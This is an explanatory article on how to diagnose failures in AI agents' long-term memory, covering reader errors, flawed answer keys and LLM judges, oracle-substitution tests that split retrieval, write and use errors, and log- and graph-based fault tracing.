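The March score of 84.0% may not reflect real skill. The new composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, which may be why they saw no such skill. But GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven.

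Both sides found that the June version had stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the March version scored 59.6%, much closer to the June version's 51.0%. Much of the drop therefore came from the June version not following an instruction that had raised the March version's score.

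GPT-4 had no memory store in these tests, but the same thing can happen to an agent that has one. If a new reader answers without searching its memory, it will seem to have forgotten everything about the user. When a reader tries to do this, AgingBench tells it once to search. A developer can likewise explicitly tell the new reader to search before it answers the library question. If it then gives 46912, the number is still in the store and the reader can find it, so the developer should fix the prompt before changing the memory.

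## The evidence was in view, or the scoring was wrong

Sometimes the memory system stores the right fact and passes it to the answering model, which still gets the answer wrong. In other cases the answer is acceptable, and the mistake is in the answer key or the grading. Improving the memory wouldn't fix either problem.

### How a reader fails with the right evidence

Deng and colleagues call an error a response error when the retrieved context contains all the necessary evidence and the model still answers incorrectly. The model may choose a competing fact, such as the uncle's library number, or an old version of the correct one.

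A reader can also combine facts badly. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) follows the LongMemEval question "How many different doctors did I visit?" through a memory system. The right answer is three, and the evidence comes from three sessions. The reader has to count Dr. Patel, who comes up in two sessions, only once and leave out a colonoscopy that the user was only considering. Claude Opus did both. An earlier, simpler set-up answered that there was no record of any doctor visits, but its search had returned none of the three sessions, so no reader could have answered correctly.

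In one of the Mem0 failures that Deng and colleagues analysed, the context included several art events from the period in question, but the reader, GPT-4.1 mini, counted one instead of four. In another, the user asked what to work on next in a script. The context indicated pacing, but the reader described an unrelated task from the third act. These descriptions come from an automatically generated report that may contain small errors. A stronger current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

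Finally, a reader can invent an answer to a question that the history never addressed. If the user never gave a library number and the agent answers 98723, no information was lost, although the failure looks like information loss because the user's number isn't in the store. The developer can tell the difference by searching the original conversations as well as the notes. In LongMemEval, 30 of the 500 questions are unanswerable, and the agent should decline to answer them. Deng and colleagues excluded such questions, so their response errors don't include these invented answers.

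The choice of reader can greatly affect how many answers are correct. Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved material to eight reader set-ups. For 462 of the 470 answerable questions, that material included every session with relevant evidence, yet the set-ups answered anywhere from 93 to 479 of the 500 questions correctly. Missing evidence explains very little of this range, but the models alone may not explain all of it, because the set-ups also differed in their tools and extra context.

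Checking the reader's answers with another model call can fix some errors but introduce others. Chanhnourack tried a verifier that corrected three wrong draft answers, but in a control test it changed 11 of 58 correct drafts to wrong ones.

### Clean evidence and the context the agent had

To measure how often the reader fails, Zhu and colleagues took the evidence directly from the history and gave it to GPT-6 Luna under three conditions:

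- *A*₁ is its accuracy with only the passages that state the right answer.
- *A*₂ is its accuracy when it also receives the passages that state competing values.
- *A*₃ is its accuracy when the researchers mix all those passages into the context it had in the original run, such as its search results or its whole notebook.

The use error in the actual context is then

1 − *A*₃ = (1 − *A*₁) + (*A*₁ − *A*₂) + (*A*₂ − *A*₃)

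1 − *A*₁ is the failure to use the answer when it stands alone, *A*₁ − *A*₂ is the failure to tell it from competitors, and *A*₂ − *A*₃ is the loss caused by the rest of the context. With clean evidence, the researchers measure only 1 − *A*₂, which excludes the loss from the rest of the context.

| Memory system | Use error with clean evidence, session 50 | In the actual context, session 8 | In the actual context, session 50 |
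|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| LightMem | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| Self-managed notebook | 3% | 2% | 8% |
| Summarize | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Consolidating | 3% | 3% | 14% |

With Mem0, the reader failed on 2% of questions when given only the relevant history, but on 20% when the same evidence was among the originally retrieved notes. The rest of the context accounts for 18 of those 20 percentage points. Testing with only the relevant history would suggest that the reader almost never fails.

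The notes are a likely cause. In the PennyTrack case, Mem0 had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was. A reader that sees such a note beside the correct passage may still answer from the note. The RAG system's context is made up of original exchanges, and there the error stayed at 2%. So the memory system may contribute to the error even when the reader has the right evidence, and better notes might help as much as a better reader.

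The 20% estimates how often the reader would fail if it always received the evidence. The researchers added the evidence for every question, including those for which Mem0 had lost it or failed to find it, so the figure isn't the share of Mem0's wrong answers that the reader caused.

### When the user asks for a task

Zhu and colleagues rewrote questions as tasks, for example turning "Who is my current nutritionist?" into a request to draft an email to the nutritionist about adding allergen-free snacks to a meal plan. The history was the same, and the reply was correct only if it named Zorbina rather than using a placeholder such as "[name]".

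Accuracy dropped in all the memory systems and settings they tested this way. They had kept only tasks that a reader could complete when given every relevant passage, so the new wording alone doesn't explain most of the drop.

The extra loss occurred at different stages in different designs. Systems that search their memory lost accuracy mainly at retrieval, because such a request gives the search little information to use, and they did worse from the earliest sessions. In systems with a notebook or summary, the name was more often already in the prompt, but the reader missed it while writing the email, which is a failure of use.

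Most of the failed replies still looked complete. The agent usually left a placeholder, omitted the name or used someone else's, and it asked the user in only a minority of cases. Some of these failures are mild, since a user can easily fill in their own nutritionist's name. Booking a study room with the uncle's membership number would be more serious.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between questions and tasks. In its test, the agent uses applications and must remember things the user no longer mentions, such as a changed meal preference or an established way of posting to Slack. Given the correct memories, the agent succeeded on 99.3% of the memory questions, but on only 83.9% of tasks that used tools and 77.4% of tasks that produced something such as a document. An agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to memory, so the gap is an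 upper limit on how much the reader's use of memory lowered task success.

### When the answer key is wrong

Stanford AI Lab researchers identify three main kinds of flawed test questions: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". Deng and colleagues use two categories for cases in which the memory system isn't at fault:

- In an annotation error, the reference answer is wrong, or the evidence listed for it doesn't support it.
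- In a judge error, the answer is acceptable but the language model that grades it marks it wrong.

Annotators examined failures from four memory systems and found 160 real failures, 67 annotation errors and three judge errors. About 30% of the apparent failures were therefore problems with the test. Some flawed questions may be counted more than once, because several systems could fail the same one.

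In one LoCoMo example, the question is how many games John has mentioned winning. The keyed answer is six, but the messages listed as evidence describe only five wins. A sixth might appear elsewhere in the conversation, in which case the key would be right and that list incomplete. In a LongMemEval example, a user asks what they bought four weeks ago as an investment for a competition. The expected answer is a set of sculpting tools, but the evidence doesn't mention a competition.

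Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports errors in 99 of the test's 1,540 answers, or 6.4%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search term someone used to find the photo, and no memory system receives that term. Another answer places "last Saturday" on a Sunday, and 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar rate in a smaller set of LoCoMo questions, with 19 of 314 answers wrong.

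Some answer keys are correct but incomplete. *Mnemosyne* (2025) criticises LoCoMo questions that require inference, such as which words describe someone's personality. A system can answer with words that other parts of the conversation support and still be marked wrong.

A program generates AgingBench's answer keys, which prevents many of these mistakes but not all. Zhu and colleagues had a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, check each question against every relevant passage. It flagged 100 of 2,667 questions (3.7%) as ambiguous, weakly supported, malformed or wrongly keyed. The rate was 6.7% in the research setting and 2.0% in the one about project decisions.

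Most of the flagged questions probably have little effect on the results. The same model scored 99.0% when it answered the questions with the full history, so it must have given the expected answer to most of the ones it had flagged. But the use error with clean evidence is only 2% to 3%, and flawed questions could account for much of that.

The scoring rules added very few errors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the rules wrongly rejected 0.26% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%.

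### Judges that are too strict or too generous

LoCoMo and LongMemEval accept free-text answers, so researchers usually have a language model grade them. Deng and colleagues found their judge too strict in the few cases where their annotators disagreed with it. For example, a user with 200 Sephora loyalty points asks how many they need to earn for a free product that requires 300. The expected answer is 100. The system replied that the product requires 300 points and that the user needs 100 more, and the judge marked this wrong. The user could have meant the total or the points still needed, and the reply gave both.

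*LazyMem* describes judges that ignored a correct answer because a cautious remark such as "no exact date is given" came after it. In *EvalMem* (2026), a judge agreed with human graders on 96.7% of 120 answers. The four disagreements involved long answers that added outdated details, hedged guesses at unanswerable questions, and different ways of writing the same date. Partial credit is harder to grade. In *A-TMA* (2026), a judge and a human agreed on 93% of 100 answers when they only had to decide whether an answer was acceptable, but on 80% when "partially correct" was a separate label.

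Even the same judge can grade the same answer differently the second time. When Chanhnourack had a judge regrade 500 answers, three verdicts changed. A second judge agreed with the first on 98.6% of those answers, and five of the seven disagreements were about questions that the system should have declined to answer.

Judges can also be too generous. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reproduces a common LoCoMo grading prompt, which instructs the judge to accept an answer if it "touches on the same topic" as the expected one. Penfield Labs tested a LoCoMo judge with deliberately wrong answers. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that were on the right topic but gave none of the details. Such a judge would probably reject 98723 as the user's library number, but it might accept "the number you gave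 when you reserved a study room".

Penfield Labs goes too far in concluding that differences in score smaller than 63% can't be interpreted, because 63% is the judge's error rate on answers written to fool it. *EdgeMem* (2026) compared a strict and a generous judge on 20,013 answers from memory systems. The generous judge accepted 17.7% of the answers that the strict one had rejected, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

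The generous judge hides retrieval failures in particular, because it accepts vague answers, and a reader tends to be vague when the search has found the right conversation but missed the detail. Deng and colleagues couldn't have found this problem in their failed cases, because their annotators looked only at answers the judge had rejected.

### Checking the score before the system

These checks should come first because later tests rely on the same answer key and judge. Suppose a developer investigates the question about John's wins by giving the reader all five messages. The reader answers five, the judge marks it wrong again, and the developer wrongly concludes that the reader can't count. *LazyMem* avoids this by removing wrong keys and judge errors before assigning failures to stages.

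Wrong answer keys also account for a larger share of apparent failures as memory systems improve. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 64 of which have wrong keys, and two systems might lose the point on all 64. If the weaker system has 400 answers marked wrong in total, the wrong keys account for 16% of its apparent failures. If the better system has only 100 marked wrong, they account for 64%.

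Outside a test there is no answer key, so the developer has to establish the right answer from the history. In the library case, this means finding the session in which the user gave 46912 and checking that they didn't change it later. The developer should then look at what the reader received. If 46912 was there with its owner's name, the developer can rerun the reader several times with the same context, and then with only the passages that state the two numbers. If the reader fails only with the full context, the surrounding notes are the likely cause. If it also fails with only those passages, the developer should try a different reader or a clearer prompt.

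## Replacing one stage at a time with a perfect substitute

If a reader answers correctly once it has the right passages, the fault came before the reader. The agent may have recorded the fact badly, or the search may have missed it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking the same questions several times, each time replacing more of the memory system with an oracle, a perfect substitute they build knowing the right answer.

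### The same questions under three conditions

| Condition | Writing | Retrieval | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent's own | The agent's own | Whatever the system normally supplies |
| P2 | The agent's own | Oracle | Every relevant item in the agent's store |
| P3 | Oracle | Oracle | Every relevant exchange in the original history |

An item is relevant if it contains the right value or a competing one. In P2 the items come from the agent's own memory, along with any mistakes the agent made when writing it, while in P3 they come from the conversation. The reader, questions, histories and checkpoints stay the same throughout.

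Let Acc(P1) be the accuracy under P1, and so on. Between P1 and P2 only the retrieval changes, so any gain measures what poor retrieval had cost:

retrieval error = Acc(P2) − Acc(P1)

Between P2 and P3, original exchanges replace the agent's stored versions of them. The gain measures what the agent lost or damaged in writing:

write error = Acc(P3) − Acc(P2)

Under P3 the reader has everything it needs, so the remaining wrong answers are its own:

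use error = 1 − Acc(P3)

The three errors sum to 1 − Acc(P1), the share of questions the original system got wrong, because Acc(P2) and Acc(P3) cancel out.

Suppose an agent's accuracy is 0.50 under P1, 0.70 under P2 and 0.96 under P3. The retrieval error is then 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, the write error is 0.96 − 0.70 = 0.26, and the use error is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. These add up to 0.50, the fraction of questions the agent got wrong under P1.

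The retrieval error is a fairly direct estimate of how much a better search could improve accuracy. With the present store, even a perfect search would raise accuracy only to about 70%. The write error is harder to use as a forecast, because P3 replaces both the search and the store, and no condition combines perfect notes with the agent's ordinary search. Better notes alone might add less than 26 points if the ordinary search missed them too, or more if they were easier to find.

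These are also net figures. The 20 points between P1 and P2 could mean 20 corrected answers, or 25 corrected and five spoiled.

### Six systems and the wrong bank

The PennyTrack case shows how this works for a single question. Six of the seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. That bank works with Alex's app, CoinWatch, while the user's app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. GPT-6 Luna was both the model inside every system and the reader.

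| System | What it had retrieved or stored | First correct under | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Retrieved both banks and PennyTrack, but nothing about whose app CoinWatch is | P2 | Retrieval |
| LightMem | Retrieved ZephyrBank | P2 | Retrieval |
| MemoryOS | Had ZephyrBank in its store but didn't retrieve it | P2 | Retrieval |
| Mem0 | Had ZephyrBank in its store, with no link to PennyTrack | P3 | Writing |
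| Summarize | Kept PennyTrack but dropped ZephyrBank | P3 | Writing |
| Consolidating | Kept only Alex's app and its bank | P3 | Writing |
| Self-managed notebook | Kept both apps, each with its bank, and recorded CoinWatch as Alex's | P1 | None |

In the RAG system, the reader searched for "budget app banking service integrates with". The passage about StarlingBank ranked above the one about ZephyrBank, and neither passage named the app it was about. Under P2, the reader also received the passages that mention CoinWatch and identify it as Alex's. These supplied the missing information about the wrong answer, StarlingBank, and the reader correctly answered ZephyrBank.

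Mem0's store held 373 items, and the relevant ones came to this:

- The user's budget app is PennyTrack, which helps manage expenses.
- The user asked where ZephyrBank is based.
- Alex's finance tracker is CoinWatch.
- "It" integrates with StarlingBank.

Under P2 the reader received these items and still answered StarlingBank. A careful person might have given the same answer, since StarlingBank is the only bank the notes connect to any app. The word "ZephyrBank" was still in the store, but the fact that it was PennyTrack's bank had been lost. A developer who checked the store only for that word would have found it and probably repaired the search, which wouldn't have been enough.

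The summaries had more obvious failures. The Summarize memory still listed PennyTrack as an app for tracking expenses, but the only bank it linked to an app was StarlingBank. It also included that the user was "looking into CoinWatch", so Alex's app looked like one the user was interested in. The Consolidating memory contained neither PennyTrack nor ZephyrBank. The same model wrote the notebook from the same history, and the notebook contained everything needed to answer the question.

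A way to find the faulty stage with less work is to check where the needed information was last present. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HoMe*, use a rule of this kind in a system that automatically improves an agent's memory software. If the retrieved text contains the information, they blame the answering stage. If only the store contains it, they blame retrieval. If neither contains it, they blame the construction of the memory.

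Someone who applied that rule by looking for the word "ZephyrBank" would pick a different stage from Zhu and colleagues in three of the six failures. RAG and LightMem had retrieved the word, so the reader would seem to be at fault. Mem0 had stored it, so the search would seem to be at fault. Applying the rule properly means checking for all the information needed to answer the question, and an AI agent that did so carefully might notice that Mem0's note lacked the link. But the agent would still be judging whether a reader could have answered from the notes, while P2 tests this by giving the notes to a reader.

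This case covers only one question, with one reported answer per system and condition. A reasoning model can answer differently on a second attempt, so any single recovery could be luck. That is unlikely for most of the systems, given what they had stored and retrieved.

### Why the oracle also returns wrong values

In Zhu and colleagues' design, a perfect search finds everything that bears on the question, so it returns StarlingBank even though the answer is ZephyrBank. The oracle doesn't mark which value is right, because choosing between the results is the reader's job.

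Without the competitors, the test could attribute a failure to the wrong stage. Suppose P2 had given the reader only Mem0's notes about PennyTrack and ZephyrBank. The reader would probably have named ZephyrBank because it was the only bank mentioned, even though no note said that the app worked with it. The failure would then have counted as a retrieval error, and the damaged note would have gone unnoticed. With the competitors included, any trouble the reader has choosing between clear passages counts toward the use error, which Zhu and colleagues divide further.

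The oracle also delivers its material the way the system normally does. If the reader usually searches, it still writes a query, and the search tool returns the oracle's items whatever the query was. If the system usually puts its whole memory in the prompt, the oracle's items replace that memory. Otherwise, the reader might improve simply because pasted text is easier to use than a search tool, and the improvement would look like the result of better retrieval.

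The oracle doesn't use the query, so a bad query counts as a retrieval error. A high retrieval error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the embedding model needs replacing. The index may be fine and the reader may be sending it a bad query, which is especially likely when a user requests a task without naming the fact it depends on. The developer can check by running a better query through the ordinary search.

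P2 also removes the other notes the reader would have seen. In the earlier test with Mem0, those notes made the reader fail far more often. Neither P2 nor P3 includes them, so the mistakes they cause are counted as retrieval or write errors, and the use error comes out too low. Zhu and colleagues describe the use error as a lower bound.

A developer can run a small version of the test on a real complaint. For the library number, the developer collects every stored note that mentions 46912 or a relative's number, gives those notes to the reader through the usual channel, and asks the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the developer repeats the test with the original messages, which isn't possible if the agent keeps only its notes. The developer has to establish the right answer first and run each condition several times.

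### A check on the test itself

The plain RAG system is a check on the method. It stores the original exchanges, so the items P2 takes from its store include every passage P3 takes from the history. Replacing the store should change nothing, so the write error should be zero.

If the write error came out at, say, 0.08, the test would be at fault. The oracle might have missed some of the stored passages, for example, or delivered them differently under the two conditions. The developer would then have good reason to distrust a write error of similar size in another system.

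This check can't catch every fault. The P2 oracle finds stored items by searching for the exact values, which always works on original text. But a memory system that rewrites its input might store "Zephyr Bank" as two words, and the oracle could miss it. That would count as a write error even though the stored fact is intact and usable. The RAG system can't reveal this problem because it never rewrites anything.

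### When an error comes out negative

The accounting assumes that no substitution lowers accuracy. Sometimes a substitution might, which would make one of the errors negative.

For example, suppose accuracy is 0.70 under P1, 0.64 under P2 and 0.96 under P3. The retrieval error is −0.06, the write error is 0.32 and the use error is 0.04. These still add up to the total error of 0.30, but the write error alone is larger than that total, so it can't sensibly be read as the fraction of questions the agent got wrong because of bad writing.

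A negative retrieval error means that the reader did better with the ordinary search than with the oracle. This could happen when an attribute has had 24 versions. The ordinary search might return only a few of them, with the current one near the top, while the oracle returns all of them and gives the reader many more chances to choose the wrong one. The oracle also leaves out remarks on the same topic that don't state a value, and some of those might have helped.

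A negative write error means that the agent's notes worked better than the conversation they came from. This is plausible because a note like "The user's library number is 46912" is easier to use than a long message about a study group that mentions the number at the end.

Small negative values can also arise by chance. Zhu and colleagues average each error within a timeline, then compute a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the timelines. If the whole interval lies below zero, they report the figure as a diagnostic anomaly, not as the size of an error. This is a cautious way to handle the negative figure, but the next figure can also mislead the developer, because a drop at P2 makes the following rise to P3 look bigger.

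### Memories that go into the prompt whole

Summarize, Consolidating and the notebook have no search for an oracle to replace, so Zhu and colleagues don't run P2 on them. They measure a joint error,

write and retrieval error = Acc(P3) − Acc(P1)

and then divide it question by question. If the right value is missing from the memory text, they count a write error. If the value is there and the reader missed it, they count a retrieval error.

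In the first example, accuracy was 0.50 under P1 and 0.96 under P3, so the joint error would be 0.46, or 46 of every 100 questions. If the value was missing for 38 of those 46, the write error would be 0.38 and the retrieval error 0.08.

Here, "retrieval error" means something closer to a failure to use the stored value. The whole memory was in the prompt, so the reader received the value but missed it or chose another. A retrieval error of 0.08 in a notebook and the same figure in a RAG system need different fixes, and comparing them across designs can mislead.

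The division also depends on a text search, which has the weakness seen in the case of Mem0's note. In the VelvetEssence example, this rule would classify the notebook's session 12 answer, MoonAura, as a retrieval error, even though the note had wrongly described the brand as a store.

The StarlingBank results for the two summaries also depend on this rule, since the summaries recovered "at P3" partly because they had no P2. The verdict is still sound, because neither summary contained ZephyrBank in any form. In a less obvious case, a developer could imitate P2 by cutting the notebook down to the notes that mention the right value or a competitor, then asking the question again. If the reader then answers correctly, the rest of the notebook had probably distracted it. If it still answers MoonAura, the note about VelvetEssence needs fixing.

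### How psychologists separated lost words from unreachable ones

The reasoning behind P2 long predates AI agents. When a person can't recall a word from a list, the word may be gone from memory, or it may still be there but the person can't retrieve it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished the two by changing only what people saw during recall.

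They played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929 of them. The words were grouped by category, and the recording named each category before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students then wrote down as many words as they could, half on a sheet of numbered blank lines and half on a sheet that listed the category names.

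Both halves of a class had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they must have had the same amount in memory, on average, when the test began. Any difference in their scores therefore had to come from retrieval.

The category names raised the score on all nine lists, though on one of the shortest lists the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was largest when each of 48 words had its own category. Students given the names then recalled about 35 words, 126% more than the 16 or so recalled by students without them.

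Everyone then took a second test with the category names. On eight of the nine lists, students who hadn't had the names on the first test recalled significantly more on the second. A second attempt alone can't explain this, because students who had the names both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second. So the first group had words in memory that they had failed to produce a few minutes earlier.

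A category name might also help a student guess. Someone who reads "four-footed animals" could write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated this effect for the list with the smallest reliable difference. Students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them. Lucky guesses should have added about 0.16 correct words, but the students got 1.7 more right. The competitors in the AgingBench oracle guard against the same problem, where a hint gives away an answer that isn't in the reader's memory.

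Tulving and Pearlstone described the unrecalled words as available but not accessible. They concluded that what someone can recall under one set of conditions doesn't reveal everything they have stored. Later psychologists still hold this view, and the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* warns that failing to recall something is not good evidence that it is permanently lost.

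The experiment gives much stronger evidence that a word survived than that one was lost, because a word that comes back when a category name is given must have been in memory, while one that doesn't might have come back with a different cue. According to the encoding-specificity principle, which *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* attributes to Tulving and colleagues, a cue helps only if its information became part of the memory when the person formed it.

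A developer can go through an agent's whole store and give the relevant notes to the reader, whereas a psychologist can't inspect a student's memory to see what remains of a list. A failure under P2 is therefore much stronger evidence of loss than a failed cue, as long as the oracle has found all the relevant notes.

### A candidate stage, not a proven cause

Zhu and colleagues say that the errors point to a candidate stage for repair. They explicitly do not present the errors as an exact breakdown of causes, partly because the method assumes that no substitution does harm and treats writing and retrieval together in prompt-only memories.

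The order of the substitutions also matters. *Fix Where It Fails* (2026), a study of software that turns images into descriptions of linked objects, notes that some errors disappear only after two repairs. Correcting the parts in a fixed order then attributes the whole error to the part corrected last. AgingBench replaces the store last, so an error that takes both better notes and a better search to fix counts entirely as a write error.

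Mem0's wrong answer may well have been one of these. Its ordinary search hadn't returned the note that mentioned ZephyrBank. P2 supplied the note, but the answer stayed wrong because the note was useless. This shows that the search wasn't the only problem, but it doesn't rule out the search as a cause.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) turns this asymmetry into a general rule for testing agents made of several parts. If replacing a part with a perfect one improves the outcome, that part is a bottleneck. If nothing improves, the tester should record the result as unresolved, because another part may be hiding the benefit.

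The rule comes from Alzahrani's tests, in a simulated market, of an investment agent that uses no language model. One part of the agent guesses whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and another part, the generator, uses that guess to produce possible future returns. The guesses were poor, yet replacing them with the true state of the market made no detectable difference to the agent's results. The generator was discarding most of the information, and even when given the true state, it reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Performance recovered when Alzahrani bypassed the generator while still using the true state. The first result therefore doesn't show that the guesses are unimportant, since the generator could have hidden any benefit from better ones. Alzahrani didn't try the bypass with the original guesses, so how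 much they matter remains unresolved.

Because Mem0's note was damaged, the test couldn't show whether a better search would have helped. A developer who improves how Mem0 writes its notes should therefore rebuild the store from the original conversations and run the conditions again. If the reader then answers ZephyrBank under P2 but still answers StarlingBank under P1, the search needs repair too.

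## Can the cause be read from logs, or must the system be rerun?

Testing an agent with perfect substitutes means rerunning it for every question, usually several times. The agent's trace, the log of what it wrote, retrieved and produced, already exists and covers every failure, including those that nobody can reproduce. Reading it takes much less work than rebuilding a memory store. If developers could find the cause of a wrong answer in the trace, they could skip most of the reruns.

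If the user's library number, 46912, was in the store but not in the search results, the trace shows that the search missed it. The trace doesn't show whether the agent would have answered correctly with the number, because that run never took place. Researchers disagree about whether one can infer this from the trace or must rerun the agent with the number in the search results.

### A run as a graph

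A log lists steps in order of time. This makes errors hard to trace in an agent with memory, because the step that damaged a note may come thousands of entries before the answer that relied on it. Deng and colleagues therefore record a run as a graph of variables and operations. A variable is a piece of data, such as a message, a note or a list of search results. An operation is a step that turns some variables into others, such as extracting facts or searching the store. One can follow the links from a message to every note the agent made from it and every answer that used those notes.

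To build the graph, the researchers add recording statements to the memory system's code. The graphs in their test averaged about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 links.

In one Mem0 case, the agent saved a note that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports shop downtown. A later update rewrote the note to say the user was working on their tennis game with a new racket. The new version left out the shop, so the agent couldn't say where the racket came from. A developer who looked only at the end of the log would see a search that returned a note about the racket and an answer that matched the note.

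Deng and colleagues look for the earliest decisive fault. An operation *o* is a candidate if it went wrong, everything upstream of it worked, and correcting its output would have rescued the answer, assuming that every later operation then worked perfectly. If *D* is the set of candidates and *t*ₒ is the time of operation *o*, the fault is

*o*\* = arg min *t*ₒ, over all *o* in *D*

which simply picks the earliest candidate. In the racket case it is the update. The original note had the shop in it, and a perfect search and a perfect reader would have found it there.

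Nobody actually makes the correction and runs the system again. A language model studies the graph and judges what would have happened, in these steps:

1. It searches the original messages with the question and the gold answer together, and starts from the question and the eight best matches.
2. It takes the earliest item on its list and inspects the operations that produced or used it.
3. If those operations handled the needed information correctly, it adds their relevant outputs to the list and continues from there.
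4. It stops when it finds the fault, or after 200 rounds.

In a second version of the method, the model searches the text of all the recorded operations by keyword instead of following links.

### How often the diagnosis is right

The researchers tested both versions on 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems: Mem0, EverMemOS, a plain RAG system and a long-context system. EverMemOS extracts memories and searches them in several steps, while the long-context system keeps up to 32,000 tokens of the conversation itself. Three people independently labelled each failure with an error type and a faulty operation. They settled disagreements by majority vote or, if there was no majority, by discussion.

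For comparison, the researchers also gave the model the log as one long text. With GPT-5.4 making the diagnosis, the results were:

| Method | Right type of error | Right operation | Tokens used per failure | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat log | 52% | 19% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| Keyword search | 54% | 46% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |
| Graph | 54% | 38% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |

All three methods were about equally good at identifying the type of error, which is easier than finding the operation a developer would have to fix because there are only a few types. The flat-log method was much worse at finding the operation. Even the best method picked the wrong one more than half the time.

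Accuracy also varied a lot between memory systems. This table gives the share of failures in which GPT-5.4 found the right operation:

| Method | Long-context | RAG | Mem0 | EverMemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat log | 0% | 52.5% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Keyword search | 7.5% | 87.5% | 55% | 35% |
| Graph | 20% | 65.8% | 59.2% | 7.5% |

The RAG system stores the conversation unchanged, so the fault can only be in retrieval or use, which leaves few operations to check. With 40 failures per system, the standard error can reach about 8 points, so the graph method's small lead on Mem0 could be due to chance. The gap between 87.5% and 7.5% for keyword search is far too large for that.

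The model making the diagnosis also matters. Keyword search found the right operation in 9% of all failures with GPT-4.1 mini and 46% with GPT-5.4. A newer model would probably do better still, so these figures are a poor guide to what log analysis can eventually achieve.

The labels are uncertain too. In the first round, before any discussion, disagreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 3% to 46%. Deng and colleagues found the Mem0 and EverMemOS cases especially hard to label. The annotators also didn't rerun the system to check their judgments about what would have happened. An accuracy of 46% therefore measures agreement with considered human opinion, which may sometimes be wrong.

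A developer investigating a real complaint would also have less information, because the method starts from the gold answer and a live agent has none. When the researchers searched for the messages containing the evidence, the top eight results included 70% of those messages if the query contained the gold answer, 62% if it contained the agent's own wrong answer, and 60% if it was the question alone. Knowing where the evidence is helps considerably. With the long-context system excluded, the graph method found the right operation 44% of the time by itself, 54% when given the evidence messages, and 58% when also given a description of how the memory system works.

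### Why the last steps get the blame

When a model diagnoses a failure from a flat log, it tends to attribute the failure to retrieval or the final answer, partly because the log is incomplete. Every memory system in the test produced logs of more than a million tokens, some approaching ten million, and Deng and colleagues had to cut them to the last 600,000. This often removed the early steps in which the agent wrote its notes. Mem0's faults often occur when the agent writes or updates a note, so the missing steps explain much of its 5% result. They also make the flat log a rather weak baseline for the graph.

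The bias remains even when the model can search the whole log. It often searches for words from the gold answer and jumps to the steps near the end. There, GPT-5.4 could usually tell real evidence from something similar, but GPT-4.1 mini often mistook a similar note for the evidence, concluded that retrieval had worked, and blamed the extraction step, near the beginning, for whatever was missing.

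*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in agents that remember both text and images. In an early version of the system, a model learned that its answer was wrong and then read the whole memory trace for that question at once. In its first diagnoses of 215 failures, the model blamed the answering stage 74% of the time. Many of these diagnoses were probably mistaken, because acting on them corrected no more answers than asking the model to answer again step by step.

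The trace in that test left out the original conversation, so the model had nothing to check the notes against. An answer based on a wrong note looks well supported. For example, if the agent has recorded 98723 as the user's own library number, the trace shows a sensible search, a relevant note and an answer that matches the note. Only the message from session 1, in which the user gives 46912, reveals the error. A trace that includes the original messages is therefore much more useful than one that begins with the notes.

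### Planting a known error

Jiang and colleagues also started from a known fault instead of guessing at the cause of a wrong answer. They took questions that an agent answered correctly, damaged its memory in one place, and observed the effect.

In one case, an agent had told a user that placing a warehouse near airports and bonded zones could cut lead times by 20–40%. The researchers changed the agent's record of this to "by a significant amount". They then asked how much lead time such a location saves, and the agent answered, "A significant amount." When the agent reviewed its answer, it detected no error, because the answer matched the record.

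A language model made most of these edits, and each edit had to pass several checks. The question had to be answerable from the records before the edit but not after it. Other questions about the same part of the conversation had to remain answerable, so that the edit damaged only one fact. For a distortion, answering from the edited records had to produce the planted wrong value.

The researchers then replayed the rest of the conversation, letting the agent update and merge its records as usual. They followed every record derived from the damaged one, a technique borrowed from computer security, where analysts track suspicious data through a program. They checked whether the error was still in memory at the end, whether the search returned a damaged record, whether the answer quoted it, and whether the answer was wrong.

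A replay can change answers even when the edit does no damage, because every later call to the model sees slightly different text. Each error in the stored records therefore had a control edit, which reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any fact. The effect of the error is

(1/|*Q*|) Σ (*c*(control answer) − *c*(answer after the error))

where *Q* is the set of questions the agent answered correctly before any edit, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

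| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Wrong answers that quote a damaged record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
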